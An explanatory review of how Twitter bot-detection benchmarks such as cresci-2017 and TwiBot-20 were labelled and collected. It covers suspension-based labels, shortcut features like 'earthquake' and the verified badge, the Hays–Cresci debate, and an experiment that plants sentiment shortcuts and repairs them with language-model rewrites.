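In April 2018 Reddit published a list of 944 accounts that it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory". The agency paid people to post propaganda, so even a correctly listed account could have been run by a person rather than a bot. Reddit also appears to have listed some accounts by mistake. Global Voices (2018) investigated a user from Omsk who had three accounts on the list, one of which had posted about a video game and growing roses. The user denied any connection to the agency. The investigator thought that having three accounts and sometimes using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, had probably triggered the ban. Within a week of a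 complaint, Reddit removed these three accounts from the list and restored them, along with a fourth belonging to an American living in Georgia who had warned Twitter about one of the agency's campaigns in 2014.

Four errors in 944 is a low rate, but it includes only the mistakes Reddit admitted. The case also shows that two platforms' bans may not be independent evidence. By 9 May Twitter had restricted nearly all of the 106 accounts whose usernames matched names on Reddit's list, including those of the American and a Brazilian marketer with no obvious tie to Russia. Global Voices concluded that Twitter had relied on the first version of the list with little or no checking. A researcher who found an account banned on both sites might take the second ban as confirmation of the first.

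### Bots that Twitter left alone

The cresci-2017 collection gives a rough idea of how many bots escape suspension. For most of its groups, Cresci and colleagues waited years and then checked which accounts Twitter had suspended.

| Group | Accounts | Suspended | Share suspended | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 3,474 | 6 | 0.2% | 3,353 |
| Retweeters of the Rome candidate | 994 | 46 | 4.6% | 946 |
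| Phone-app promoters | 3,457 | 134 | 3.9% | 3,322 |
| Amazon advertisers | 467 | 0 | 0% | 465 |
| Spammers from an older study | 1,000 | 86 | 8.6% | 889 |
| Senders of scam links | 100 | 99 | 99% | 1 |
| Purchased fake followers | 3,351 | 2,462 | 73.5% | 851 |

Labelling these accounts by their bans would have produced a "bot" class of 2,833 accounts, all but six of them bots. But about nine in ten would have been fake followers or senders of scam links, the crudest bots in the collection. The "human" class, the accounts still active, would have contained 6,474 bots and 3,353 people, so 66% of it would have been bots.

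The 66% figure can't be generalised to Twitter as a whole, because the collection is mostly bots. The same kind of error would occur elsewhere, though. The bots mislabelled as human are the ones that look most like people, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to classify them as human.

These calculations assume that the collection's own labels are correct. Cresci and colleagues conclude from the low suspension rates that Twitter can't detect social spambots, but the rates would also be low if some of these accounts had belonged to people. The accounts in the Rome group were more likely automated, because they retweeted every post from one politician within minutes. The fake followers are the table's strongest evidence that bans help distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones, because the researchers bought them and so did not need to judge their behaviour. Twitter suspended nearly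 three-quarters of them and almost none of the genuine accounts.

Heavy activity doesn't seem to make a ban more likely. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) followed bots that manipulated Twitter's trending topics in Turkey. By February 2023, roughly 40% of them had been suspended or deactivated, and the share was about the same for accounts seen in one attack as for those seen in more than 20. According to the study, this suggests that Twitter removed bots in bulk at certain times instead of responding to what each one did. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) likewise found no link between hyperactivity and suspension among accounts that tweeted about the 2018 US midterms.

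### The date of the check

Whether an account gets a ban-based label depends on when researchers check for bans. Majó-Vázquez et al. cite research on Twitter spam in which up to 92% of suspensions came within three days of the fraudulent activity. But *How does Twitter account moderation work* (2022) describes a study of more than two million suspended accounts, over 60% of which had been active for more than two years. A team that checked after a month would have labelled most of the spammers as bots and many of the long-lived accounts as human.

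Datasets that use bans as bot labels rarely include bots that Twitter removes within hours. Twitter returns an error code when someone requests a suspended account's profile, so a team can only use accounts whose data it saved before the suspension.

Twitter's enforcement also changed over time. According to Majó-Vázquez et al., Twitter mostly suspended accounts that other users had reported until the beginning of 2018, when it began to suspend accounts proactively and in bulk. It suspended 70 million accounts in May and June 2018, according to Inquirer's *Twitter suspended 58 million accounts in 4Q 2017*. An account that behaved the same way throughout could have been labelled "human" in a dataset checked in 2016 and "bot" in one checked in the summer of 2018. Twitter did not disclose when or why it had suspended an account, so researchers can't correct for this.

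### How many suspended accounts are bots?

The best-known evidence against using bans as bot labels comes from Majó-Vázquez et al., who collected 76 million tweets by 8,058,085 accounts during the 2017 elections in France, the UK and Germany. On 22 May 2018, they found that Twitter had suspended 394,134 of these accounts, or 4.89%. (The article's text gives 349,134, apparently with two digits swapped, since its counts for the three countries add up to 394,134.) They report that only 0.67% of the suspended accounts were "suspected or potential bots" and conclude that people ran the overwhelming majority. Reubold and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to treat suspended accounts as bots.

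The 0.67% can't support that conclusion. The researchers defined a potential bot as any account, other than a media outlet, that was active on at least 70% of the campaign's days, averaged 20 posts a day, and followed more than 1.5 accounts for every follower it had. They found 2,349 such accounts among all eight million, suspended or not, and 2,349 divided by the misprinted 349,134 is 0.67%. They do not report how many of the 2,349 Twitter had suspended, but at most 0.6% of suspended accounts met the definition.

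The rule is also so strict that only about 3 in 10,000 accounts in the dataset met it. Seventy per cent of a campaign was about 26 days, so the rule excludes any spambot that Twitter banned in its first three weeks. It would also have excluded the Rome botnet, whose accounts posted only a few tweets a day.

Other results in the same study fit bots and people equally well. Most of the suspended accounts had opened shortly before the elections. They tended to have fewer followers, longer screen names and fewer original tweets than other accounts. Automated accounts often look like this, but so do throwaway accounts that people open for a campaign. The suspended accounts also linked more often to news about immigration, terrorism and Islam in the UK and Germany, and in France they retweeted Marine Le Pen more than anyone else. The study is therefore good evidence that Twitter's bans caught many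 accounts engaged in political argument, but weak evidence about whether those accounts were automated.

Beskow and Carley got a very different figure from a random sample of one million of the 27 million accounts that had tweeted about Covid-19 between 15 March and 30 April 2020. Twitter had suspended 9,639 of the sampled accounts, and their detector, BotHunter, classed 73.4% of those as bot-like. But it also classed 42% of all the accounts in the data as bot-like, including Fox News, MSNBC and CBS News. Suspended accounts were therefore about 1.75 times as likely as accounts in general to be classed as bot-like, a much smaller difference than the 73.4% suggests.

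The two studies cover different events and years, but most of the gap between 0.67% and 73.4% probably comes from how each defined a bot. The results of two other studies fall in between. *Down the bot hole* (2020) compared the bot scores of 38,000 suspended accounts with those of 22,700 verified ones. Thousands of the suspended accounts had high scores, but the study's summary figure is that more than half scored above 0.15, far below the usual cut-off of 0.5. *Brexit and bots* (2021) found that, around the UK election of December 2019, suspended users tweeted more than ordinary users and much more than the bots its method detected. The number of detected bots rose steeply in the last week of the campaign and fell after election day, while the activity of suspended users followed a different pattern. If the method identified bots correctly, most of the accounts Twitter suspended were not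 bots.

### Using later bans to check labels

Researchers also use bans to check labels obtained another way. In the cashtag study of accounts behind suspicious tweets about stocks, Cresci et al. turned each account's sequence of actions into a string of letters and classed accounts with unusually similar strings as bots. They classed 18,509 of the 25,957 accounts this way. Twitter suspended 9,490 of the accounts (37%) between November 2017 and May 2018, and the researchers had labelled 8,887 of those (94%) as bots.

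If Twitter had suspended accounts at random, the figure would have been about 71% rather than 94%, because 71% of all the accounts had the bot label. The suspension rates are more informative, since Twitter suspended 48% of the labelled bots and 8% of the other accounts. The labels are clearly related to what Twitter was looking for.

However, Twitter and the researchers' method may both have been detecting coordination, which Twitter's rules penalise and the method uses letter strings to measure. If a stock promoter had paid people to retweet the same messages by hand, both could have flagged those accounts, and the agreement would have looked just as good.

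Cresci et al. also treat agreement and disagreement with Twitter differently. They call the suspensions a clear demonstration that many of the accounts were bots. Twitter did not suspend 9,622 of their labelled bots, which they attribute to its caution and the superiority of their own method. In the earlier study, where Twitter suspended fewer than 4% of the social spambots, Cresci and colleagues again concluded that Twitter had missed them. This check is circular because it treats a suspension as evidence for the label and the lack of one as Twitter's mistake, so it can't show that a label is wrong.

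Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning for midterm-2018 in their data-selection paper. They identified the bots by suspicious patterns in account creation and tweet times, and they write that Twitter's later suspension of most of them confirms the labels. But Twitter has the same timestamps and could have suspended the accounts for the same patterns.

In *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021), Shevtsov, Tzagkarakis and colleagues counted suspended accounts as bots. They studied accounts that had tweeted about the 2020 US election and kept those on which Botometer and another tool, Bot Sentinel, agreed. This gave them 2,180 bots and 7,267 normal accounts. Botometer can't score a suspended account, so they added 2,389 suspended accounts to the bots. More than half of the 4,569 accounts labelled as bots therefore got that label because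 of a ban.

Six months later the team compared its labels with Twitter's removals. In the bot class, 51% of the accounts were suspended and another 34% had been removed, compared with 1.9% and 6.3% of the normal accounts. Much of this agreement was there from the start, because 2,389 accounts were already suspended when the team labelled them. That is slightly more than the number of suspended accounts in the bot class six months later (51% of 4,569, or about 2,330). Counting the already suspended accounts again does not test the labels.

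The check still has some value when the 2,389 accounts are left out. About 3,880 accounts, or 85% of the bot class, were gone. Even if these included all 2,389, about 1,490 of the 2,180 accounts that the tools had labelled as bots must also have gone. That is roughly 69%, compared with 8% of the normal accounts.

That difference is large, but it isn't a reliable test of automation either. Bot Sentinel's developer trained it largely on tweets from accounts that Twitter had penalised, and designed it to find harassment and disinformation whether or not software was involved. A tool built that way should be good at predicting Twitter's next suspensions. Users may also have deleted some of the missing accounts themselves, since Majó-Vázquez et al. point out that outsiders can't tell whether Twitter or the owner removed an account. Shevtsov and colleagues think Twitter is too slow to supply labels,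 because they found that its suspensions lagged by about two months.

### Bans that shrink datasets

Bans also remove accounts from datasets that already have labels. When a team re-downloads the profiles for a published list of accounts, Twitter returns nothing for the missing ones. Beskow and Carley describe having to request each missing account individually to find out whether Twitter had suspended it or its owner had deleted it. A team that skips this step has a smaller dataset and no record of why the accounts are missing.

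The cresci-2017 dataset has 10,894 bots in the TwiBot-22 paper and 7,049 in the data-selection paper. Suspended and deleted accounts make up about three-quarters of the 3,845 missing bots. In the groups that Cresci and colleagues checked, Twitter had already suspended 2,827 bots by the time of the 2017 study, and 68 others had been deleted.

Something else must explain the remaining quarter and most of the missing human accounts. The human class fell from 3,474 to 2,764, although Twitter had suspended only six of those accounts by 2017. Accounts also become unavailable when their owners delete them or make them private, and teams sometimes leave out accounts with incomplete data. Twitter may also have suspended more accounts later. Bans don't fully explain the missing bots in cresci-stock-2018 either. The suspensions up to May 2018 would have left 9,622 labelled bots, but the published benchmark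 has 7,102.

The losses change what a classifier learns, because Twitter removed some kinds of bots more than others. Fake followers made up 31% of the bots in the original cresci-2017. Only 851 of them were still active in 2017, so they make up at most 12% of the bots in the version that Yang and colleagues used, unless Twitter later reinstated some.

A ban can either put an account in a dataset's "bot" class or remove it, depending on when the researchers saved the profiles. If they saved the profiles first and used later bans as labels, the "bot" class consists of the bots that Twitter caught. If they started from a list of labelled bots and downloaded the profiles later, the banned accounts were no longer available, so the class consists of the bots that Twitter missed. A classifier trained on the first kind of dataset and tested on the second would have to detect bots like those its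 training data had labelled human.

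## Features that reveal how the accounts were collected

Twitter's bans and the places where researchers look for accounts both affect which accounts end up in a dataset. When a team collects its bots from one place and its humans from another, the training algorithm cannot distinguish differences between the places from differences between bots and humans.

If a team buys 1,000 fake followers from an online shop and takes 1,000 humans from a birdwatchers' forum, a classifier could separate the two groups very well by checking whether an account has ever used the word "heron". This check would be useless on accounts from anywhere else, because bots can tweet about herons too, and most people don't.

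### Shortcuts, weak signals and memorised quirks

In that dataset "heron" is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label for reasons unrelated to automation. In ordinary overfitting, a classifier memorises quirks of individual training accounts, such as one bot's exact follower count, and does worse on held-out accounts that lack those quirks. The shortcut still works on held-out accounts because the humans among them are birdwatchers too.

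A shortcut also differs from weak evidence. Posting through the night is weak evidence of automation. Some people work night shifts and many bots keep office hours, so a classifier that relied on it would make a lot of mistakes. But the connection with software is real, so it should carry over, roughly, to accounts from elsewhere. With invented figures, the accuracy of the three might look like this:

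| What the classifier relies on | Training accounts | Held-out accounts, same dataset | Accounts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised quirks | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| A shortcut | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A weak real signal | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The shortcut looks best on held-out accounts, which is the test that most papers report.

### How Cresci's group gathered its accounts

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015) describe two sources for the human accounts in cresci-2015 in *Fame for sale*. For one of them, the team opened a Twitter account called @TheFakeProject in December 2012 and asked people to follow it only if they were not fake. It had 574 followers within twelve days. The team sent each follower a link to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for software, and kept the 469 who solved it. These were researchers, journalists and social-media experts,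 mostly from Italy.

The other 1,481 humans came from a pool of 84,033 accounts that had used the hashtag #elezioni2013 around Italy's general election of February 2013. The team removed politicians, parties, journalists and bloggers, and sampled from the roughly 40,000 accounts that remained. Two sociologists then spent about two months checking the sample by hand. The team discarded accounts that had no biography or no profile picture.

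Cresci and colleagues got their bots by ordering 1,000 fake followers from each of three shops, for $19, $14 and $13. Two shops delivered more than they promised. Twitter suspended 155 of the third shop's accounts almost immediately, leaving 3,351 in total. The researchers call this set illustrative rather than exhaustive.

Some of the differences between these two classes are real signals. The fake followers had 19 followers each on average and the humans had 916, while both followed about 450 accounts. One would expect fake followers to show this pattern, since they exist only to follow others.

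Other differences come from how the team collected the accounts. For 1,481 of the humans, about three-quarters of the total, the team required a biography and a profile picture. It also used these accounts to test bloggers' rules for recognising fakes, two of which were that a real person's profile has a picture and a biography. The accounts were almost certain to pass those two rules because the team had selected them for having both. All 1,481 people had also used one Italian hashtag, which followers bought from a shop had little reason to use.

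For cresci-2017, Cresci and colleagues kept the fake followers and added eight more groups, each of which they found in its own way.

| Group | How the team found the accounts | Accounts | Average year opened | Tweets per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | Answered a question on Twitter | 3,474 | 2011 | 2,412 |
| Rome candidate's bots | Retweeted the candidate | 991 | 2012 | 1,625 |
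| Phone-app promoters | Used the hashtag #TALNTS | 3,457 | 2014 | 124 |
| Amazon advertisers | Tweeted suspicious Amazon links | 464 | 2011 | 3,057 |
| Older spammers | Came from another team's training set | 1,000 | 2009 | 145 |
| Senders of scam links | Mentioned users in tweets that promised a cash prize | 100 | 2014 | 750 |
| Job-offer bots, group 1 | Tweeted job offers repeatedly | 433 | 2013 | 13,383 |
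| Job-offer bots, group 2 | Tweeted job offers repeatedly | 1,128 | 2009 | 118 |
| Fake followers | Bought from three shops | 3,351 | 2012 | 58 |

The team checked the accounts it found this way and labelled as bots 50% of the Rome candidate's retweeters, 94.5% of the #TALNTS users and 89% of the Amazon advertisers.

A classifier could use features other than automation to separate these bots from the humans. Four of the groups, which contain 82% of the bots, average fewer than 150 tweets per account, compared with 2,412 for the humans, so low tweet counts alone could identify many of the bots. The app promoters' accounts are also about three years newer than the humans'.

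Language can also reveal how the accounts were collected. Hays and colleagues say the Rome bots often tweeted in Italian, and the first version of *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the humans tweeted in English. The 2017 paper includes a test set with equal numbers of these bots and humans, so a classifier that reads tweets could do well on it by recognising Italian.

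In each of the two later Cresci collections, the bots and humans came from a single pool. For cresci-rtbust-2019, according to Yang and colleagues, the team hand-labelled about 1,000 accounts from a set of Italian retweeters, and 693 of them are in the published dataset. For cresci-stock-2018, the team used five months of tweets about selected stocks.

### Why all the humans had tweeted "earthquake"

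In the 2017 paper, Cresci and colleagues describe the genuine accounts as a random sample. They write that they contacted Twitter users at random with a simple question, and cite a method called hybrid crowdsensing. *Hybrid Crowdsensing* (2017), by Avvenuti, Bellomo and colleagues, including Cresci, describes a system for gathering information in an emergency. The system collects posts that may be relevant, then asks the people who wrote them for more detail.

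The human class in one of the most widely used bot datasets consists of people who answered a bot. The bot replied to people who tweeted the word "earthquake" and asked about their situation. The researchers later counted those who answered as verified humans.

That is good evidence that the accounts belonged to people, but they were not a random sample of Twitter users. A reader of the 2017 paper would have had to follow the citation to learn this. Hays and colleagues noticed it only after training a classifier and looking up some of the human accounts. They first traced the data to a different disaster study by the same group, and corrected this after Cresci's team pointed out the mistake.

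The classifier that led them there was a decision tree with a single condition. They had turned every word in the dataset's tweets into a feature, set to 1 if an account had used the word and 0 if it hadn't. The algorithm then selected the feature that best separated the classes, which was "earthquake".

Bots make up about 76% of cresci-2017, so the Gini impurity before any split is $2 \times 0.76 \times 0.24 \approx 0.36$. If every human and no bot had used the word, both sides of the split would have an impurity of zero, the lowest possible value. In practice the tree's accuracy was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for calling every account a bot. A second tree with a different single condition also reached 0.98. The best published model for this dataset, a neural network that uses the tweets' text, classifies nearly every account correctly.

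The "earthquake" tree would give absurd results outside the dataset. If 20 of 1,000 ordinary people had ever tweeted the word, the tree would label the other 980 as bots.

### Small trees against the best published models

Hays and colleagues then checked whether cresci-2017 was unusual. They trained trees of depths one to four on each of eleven benchmark datasets that several peer-reviewed detection papers had used. A tree of depth four applies at most four conditions to any one account. They reported the shallowest tree that came within 2.5% of the best one.

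They set up the comparison to favour the published models. For each dataset they recorded the highest accuracy and the highest F1 in the literature, even when the two came from different models. They also limited each tree to the types of feature the published model had used, so a tree could not use tweets if the model had used only profiles.

The table below shows their results. It also gives the accuracy of giving every account the same label, which we added, and our note on whether the bots and humans came from the same source.

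| Dataset | Same source for both classes? | Tree depth | Accuracy | Accuracy with one label for all | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | No | 3 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| cresci-2017 | No | 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 2 |
| midterm-2018 | Yes, election tweets | 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1 |
| pan-2019 | No, a merger of several datasets | 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 3 |
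| caverlee-2011 | No | 2 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 8 |
| TwiBot-20 | Yes, one crawl | 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 5 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | Yes, stock tweets | 3 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.80 | no published result |
| yang-2013 | Yes, one crawl | 4 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 3 |
| gilani-2017 | Yes, Twitter's live stream | 3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 9 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | Yes, Italian retweets | 4 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 22 |
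| feedback-2019 | Yes, accounts that Botometer users reported as errors | 3 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1 |

The trees' accuracy is within ten points of the best model's on every dataset that allows a comparison except rtbust, but accuracy makes some of them look better than they are. On yang-2013, where ten in eleven accounts are human, the tree is only 3 points behind on accuracy but 19 points behind on F1, because it misses many bots. Hays and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance. When they trained a depth-four tree on equal numbers of bots and humans, its F1 came within 3% of the best. On feedback-2019, the tree is 15 points behind on F1.

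The trees' balanced accuracy is at least 0.90 on all four datasets whose classes came from different sources, and at most 0.80 on six of the seven whose classes came from the same source. The exception is midterm-2018, but the Botometer team chose its bots by their suspicious timing and its humans by hand. This pattern is what one would expect if much of the trees' success came from differences between sources, though the bots in the same-source datasets may simply be harder to recognise. Eleven datasets are too few to settle the matter, and pan-2019 contains parts of the other three different-source datasets.

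The tree may have failed on rtbust because the dataset has no shortcut, or because Hays and colleagues lacked the data that might reveal one. Cresci's group had identified the bots by their suspicious retweet timing, and the best model used the time between an account's retweets, which Hays and colleagues did not have. They suspect that a simple rule based on those times would also score highly, but they could not test this.

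### Creation dates and verified badges

The decision tree trained on caverlee-2011 relies heavily on the date an account was opened. Collection of the dataset's spam accounts began in December 2009 and lasted about eight months. Spam accounts don't last long, because users report them and Twitter removes them, so very few of the bot accounts had been opened more than a month before collection began, while the human accounts could be much older.

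Spam accounts tend to be young, so a classifier could fairly use account age, but the calendar date the tree learned is a shortcut. If its rule amounts to "opened after November 2009", the tree would classify everyone who joined Twitter in the following decade as a bot.

Using an account's age instead of its opening date doesn't fully solve the problem, because age depends on when the profile was downloaded. An account opened in January 2009 is one year old in a dataset from 2010 and nine years old in one from 2018. A classifier trained on both datasets could use age to tell them apart, which would help it predict the label if one dataset has more bots than the other. Yang and colleagues left age out of their 20 features because they consider it an artefact of collection time, unrelated to bot behaviour. Their tests also showed that including it made the classifier less accurate. Age still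 affects five of the 20 features, which are rates, such as tweets per hour, calculated by dividing a count by the account's age.

The tree for TwiBot-20 checks only whether an account has Twitter's verified badge. It labels verified accounts human and all others bots, and its accuracy is 0.82, five points below the best published model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of bots and humans it labels correctly, is 0.80. Even if it labelled every bot correctly, reaching that average would require at least about 60% of the humans in the test set to have had the badge, which Twitter gave to only a small minority of its users.

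Hays and colleagues suggest two reasons why verified accounts are overrepresented among the accounts labelled human in TwiBot-20. The TwiBot-20 team began its crawl from well-known, verified users, who tend to follow one another. The team also discarded accounts when its annotators disagreed too much, but it labelled verified accounts human automatically, so none were discarded for this reason.

The badge is partly a real signal too, because Twitter checked who was behind a verified account. But it gives almost no information about unverified accounts, and nearly all accounts are unverified. When Yang and colleagues added 1,987 verified users to their data as extra humans, they set the badge to "false" for all of them so that their classifier could not use it to identify them.

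### The reply from Cresci and colleagues

Cresci's group replied in March 2023 with a paper that responded only to Hays and colleagues. The latest version, from July 2025, is a broader defence of the field and adds Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of the Botometer team as authors. *Social Science Computer Review* published *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025) online that September.

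Cresci, Yang and colleagues argue that the trees depend on leaked information about how researchers collected the accounts, which someone looking for unknown bots would not have. They say a detector that exploits this information will do very well on the known accounts and badly on new ones. They call detectors built on features like the verified badge unrealistic, and say that Hays and colleagues used them to exaggerate the limitations of more general models. They also consider the comparison unfair, because each tree specialises in the one dataset it was trained on and is compared there with models built for wider use.

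This is a good objection to the conclusion that the published models are no better than one-question trees. A pupil who has seen the answers to an exam can match a good pupil's score, and this doesn't count against the good pupil. Hays and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they write that they are not proposing their trees as useful detectors.

Cresci and colleagues objected in 2023 that Hays and colleagues had used their knowledge of the collection keywords to build the "earthquake" tree. Hays and colleagues say the algorithm found the word among all the others, and that they learned where it came from afterwards. The test is still flawed despite the objection, because any model trained on the same tweets could find the word too, without anyone intending it to. Nobody has shown that the neural network with the near-perfect score relies on "earthquake", but its score doesn't rule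 this out.

A feature that reveals how one dataset was collected can be a normal part of a detector elsewhere. Nobody ever proposed "has tweeted 'earthquake'" as a way to detect bots, but the verified badge is one of the 20 features in Yang and colleagues' detector. It is a minor feature there, and they neutralised it for one group of humans.

Cresci and colleagues' second main argument is that bots come in botnets, whose accounts resemble each other because they share an operator and a purpose. Any dataset that contains a botnet will therefore have peculiar features that a simple decision tree can find, and these reflect what bots are like rather than careless data collection.

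This explanation fits the groups in cresci-2017 that are botnets. The app promoters all used #TALNTS because their job was to promote the app, and a rule based on that hashtag would catch real bots, but only those ones. The explanation doesn't account for "earthquake", which is a peculiarity of the humans, who had no common operator, or for TwiBot-20, where the badge is also a feature of the humans.

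A third argument is that the better data Hays and colleagues call for can't exist. An unbiased, comprehensive dataset would need a random sample of all bots, and nobody knows how many botnets there are or what most of them look like, since their operators try to stay hidden. This is probably right about bots, but it is less of an obstacle for human accounts, which a team can draw from the same tweets as the bots, as Cresci's group did for rtbust. Hays and colleagues also recommend steps that don't need a perfect dataset, such as documenting how the accounts were collected and training a simple decision tree alongside any complex model.

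Cresci and colleagues add that Hays and colleagues wrote about bot detection in general but tested only supervised classifiers. Some newer methods look for suspiciously similar accounts without using labels, so they can't learn a shortcut to the label during training. This limits what the trees can show, but Botometer and most of the models that researchers train on these benchmarks are supervised.

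The two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Cresci and colleagues accept that many bot datasets contain biases, that simple trees can reveal them, and that supervised detectors generalise poorly. They object to Hays and colleagues presenting the poor generalisation as new, saying that earlier papers, including their own, had already reported it. In the first version, Cresci and colleagues called the trees' features "awful" for bot detection and said the analysis showed that the datasets are "biased to a certain extent".

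Neither version gives a reason to treat a score of 0.98 on cresci-2017 as evidence that a classifier recognises automation. The trees can't establish how much the published models depend on shortcuts, which requires tests on accounts from other datasets.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Researchers can also create a shortcut themselves and test how a detector responds to it. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI 2026. They used accounts from cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and TwiBot-20, and represented each account by five of its tweets.

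Researchers chose four attributes that need not be related to automation and used existing language models to sort accounts into two opposing groups for each attribute.

- **Sentiment:** positive or negative.
- **Emotion:** anticipation and optimism, or joy.
- **Topic:** daily life, or pop culture and sports.
- **Values:** for example pleasure and achievement, or independent thought and the security of society.

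To plant a shortcut, the researchers took all the training bots from one group and all the training humans from the other. For sentiment, the bots were cheerful and the humans were gloomy. They tested the detector on a reversed set, with gloomy bots and cheerful humans, and on a neutral set, in which sentiment was unrelated to the label. Every set had equal numbers of bots and humans. The training sets had about 1,550 accounts for cresci-2015, 864 for cresci-2017 and 4,100 for TwiBot-20.

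The main detector used RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, and a small neural network that learned to classify those lists. The table gives the detector's accuracy. The "repaired" columns refer to one of the team's remedies.

| Dataset | Attribute | Normal training, neutral test | Planted, neutral test | Planted and repaired, neutral test | Planted, reversed test | Planted and repaired, reversed test |
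|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | Sentiment | 0.955 | 0.780 | 0.907 | 0.565 | 0.864 |
| cresci-2015 | Emotion | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.849 | 0.923 |
| cresci-2015 | Topic | 0.973 | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| cresci-2015 | Values | 0.928 | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.659 | 0.615 |
| cresci-2017 | Sentiment | 0.900 | 0.625 | 0.836 | 0.287 | 0.690 |
| cresci-2017 | Emotion | 0.940 | 0.766 | 0.803 | 0.555 | 0.628 |
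| cresci-2017 | Topic | 0.885 | 0.757 | 0.867 | 0.587 | 0.839 |
| cresci-2017 | Values | 0.894 | 0.755 | 0.869 | 0.514 | 0.830 |
| TwiBot-20 | Sentiment | 0.685 | 0.523 | 0.580 | 0.051 | 0.415 |
| TwiBot-20 | Emotion | 0.687 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.110 | 0.400 |
| TwiBot-20 | Topic | 0.684 | 0.535 | 0.635 | 0.164 | 0.522 |
| TwiBot-20 | Values | 0.679 | 0.550 | 0.614 | 0.180 | 0.488 |

A classifier that used only the planted attribute would get every account wrong on the reversed test and half right on the neutral test. On TwiBot-20, the detector came very close to this when the planted attribute was sentiment, scoring 0.051 on the reversed test and 0.523 on the neutral test.

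The gap between a detector's accuracy on the two tests gives a rough idea of how strongly it relied on the shortcut. Suppose the detector follows the planted attribute for a share $s$ of the accounts and classifies a share $r$ of all accounts correctly on other grounds. Its accuracy is then $r$ on the reversed test and $r + s/2$ on the neutral one, so $s$ is twice the gap. For sentiment, the estimate of $s$ is about 0.94 on TwiBot-20, 0.68 on cresci-2017 and 0.43 on cresci-2015. For topic on cresci-2015, it is only 0.04.

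The results probably differ because tweets distinguish bots from humans better in some datasets than in others. In cresci-2015, bought followers and Italian voters write very differently, so the detector could classify accounts with little help from the planted attribute. In TwiBot-20 it had few other useful clues, since even normal training classifies only 68% of accounts correctly.

Zheng and colleagues also found that information about who follows whom did not protect a detector. They tested BotRGCN, which combines the text with the follower network. On TwiBot-20 with planted sentiment, its accuracy was 0.060 on the reversed test and 0.522 on the neutral one. An existing method for removing spurious correlations didn't prevent the problem. In some cases the detectors also became more confident while making more mistakes.

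These shortcuts were created for the experiment. No real dataset has only cheerful bots and gloomy humans, and Zheng and colleagues report that in cresci-2017 the topics of bots and humans hardly differ. The experiment shows that detectors will use a superficial difference when it perfectly separates bots from humans in the training data, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks contain these four shortcuts.

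In cresci-2017, a single word separates nearly all the humans from nearly all the bots. Comparing broad categories such as "daily life" and "sports" would not reveal this, so similar topics among humans and bots do not rule out collection artifacts in the dataset.

### Repairing the training data with a language model

Zheng and colleagues tried to fix this problem by asking a DeepSeek language model to reverse the planted attribute in the training tweets while changing as few words as possible. For example, "Having a hard time with heaps & priority queues" became a tweet about having a great time with them. The model changed about three words in ten on average.

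They used the rewritten tweets in three ways. The simplest was to choose, for each account, a mixture of original and rewritten tweets that balanced the attribute. With five tweets there are 32 possible mixtures, and the team took the one with the lowest bias score:

$$f=\left|e^{P-U}-e^{N-U}\right|$$

Here $P$, $N$ and $U$ are the shares of positive, negative and neutral tweets. An account with four positive tweets and one neutral one has a score of about 1.0. If negative rewrites replace two of the positive tweets, the score falls to zero.

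Another remedy was to balance the whole training set, using original tweets for half of each class and rewritten ones for the other half. The most elaborate remedy was to retrain RoBERTa itself on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten tweets, so that it would produce similar numbers for both versions and ignore the attribute. The "repaired" columns in the table show the results of this last remedy.

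The team reports an average relative improvement of 56% across its methods, but that figure is hard to interpret because a very low starting accuracy inflates relative gains. On the reversed TwiBot-20 test, accuracy rises from 0.051 to 0.415, a relative gain of over 700%, yet the detector is still less accurate than a coin toss.

Averaged over the four attributes, retraining RoBERTa recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on the neutral test for cresci-2017, half for TwiBot-20 and a third for cresci-2015. Mixing the tweets worked better on cresci-2015, recovering two-thirds. Some repairs lowered accuracy. When the team used the retrained RoBERTa with BotRGCN on cresci-2015, accuracy for planted topics fell from 0.968 to 0.903, because there had been almost no loss to recover.

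The remedy also depends on knowing which attribute to repair. The instructions to the language model named the attribute, so someone had to suspect sentiment before the model could reverse it. A team that balanced sentiment, emotion, topic and values in cresci-2017 could still leave "earthquake" in the tweets of the dataset's human accounts.

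## Testing on datasets the classifier was not trained on

A detector that relies on a word like "earthquake" to identify bots can do well when tested on accounts from the collection it was trained on. It will probably fail on accounts that other people gathered for another purpose, so researchers also test on those.

### Three ways to hold accounts back

The simplest design trains a classifier on one dataset and tests it on another, for every ordered pair, so ten datasets give 90 results. Each result shows only whether the differences between bots and humans in the first dataset also separate them in the second. Poor results are weak evidence about tools trained on many datasets at once, because nobody would release a detector trained only on, for example, the 693 accounts of cresci-rtbust-2019.

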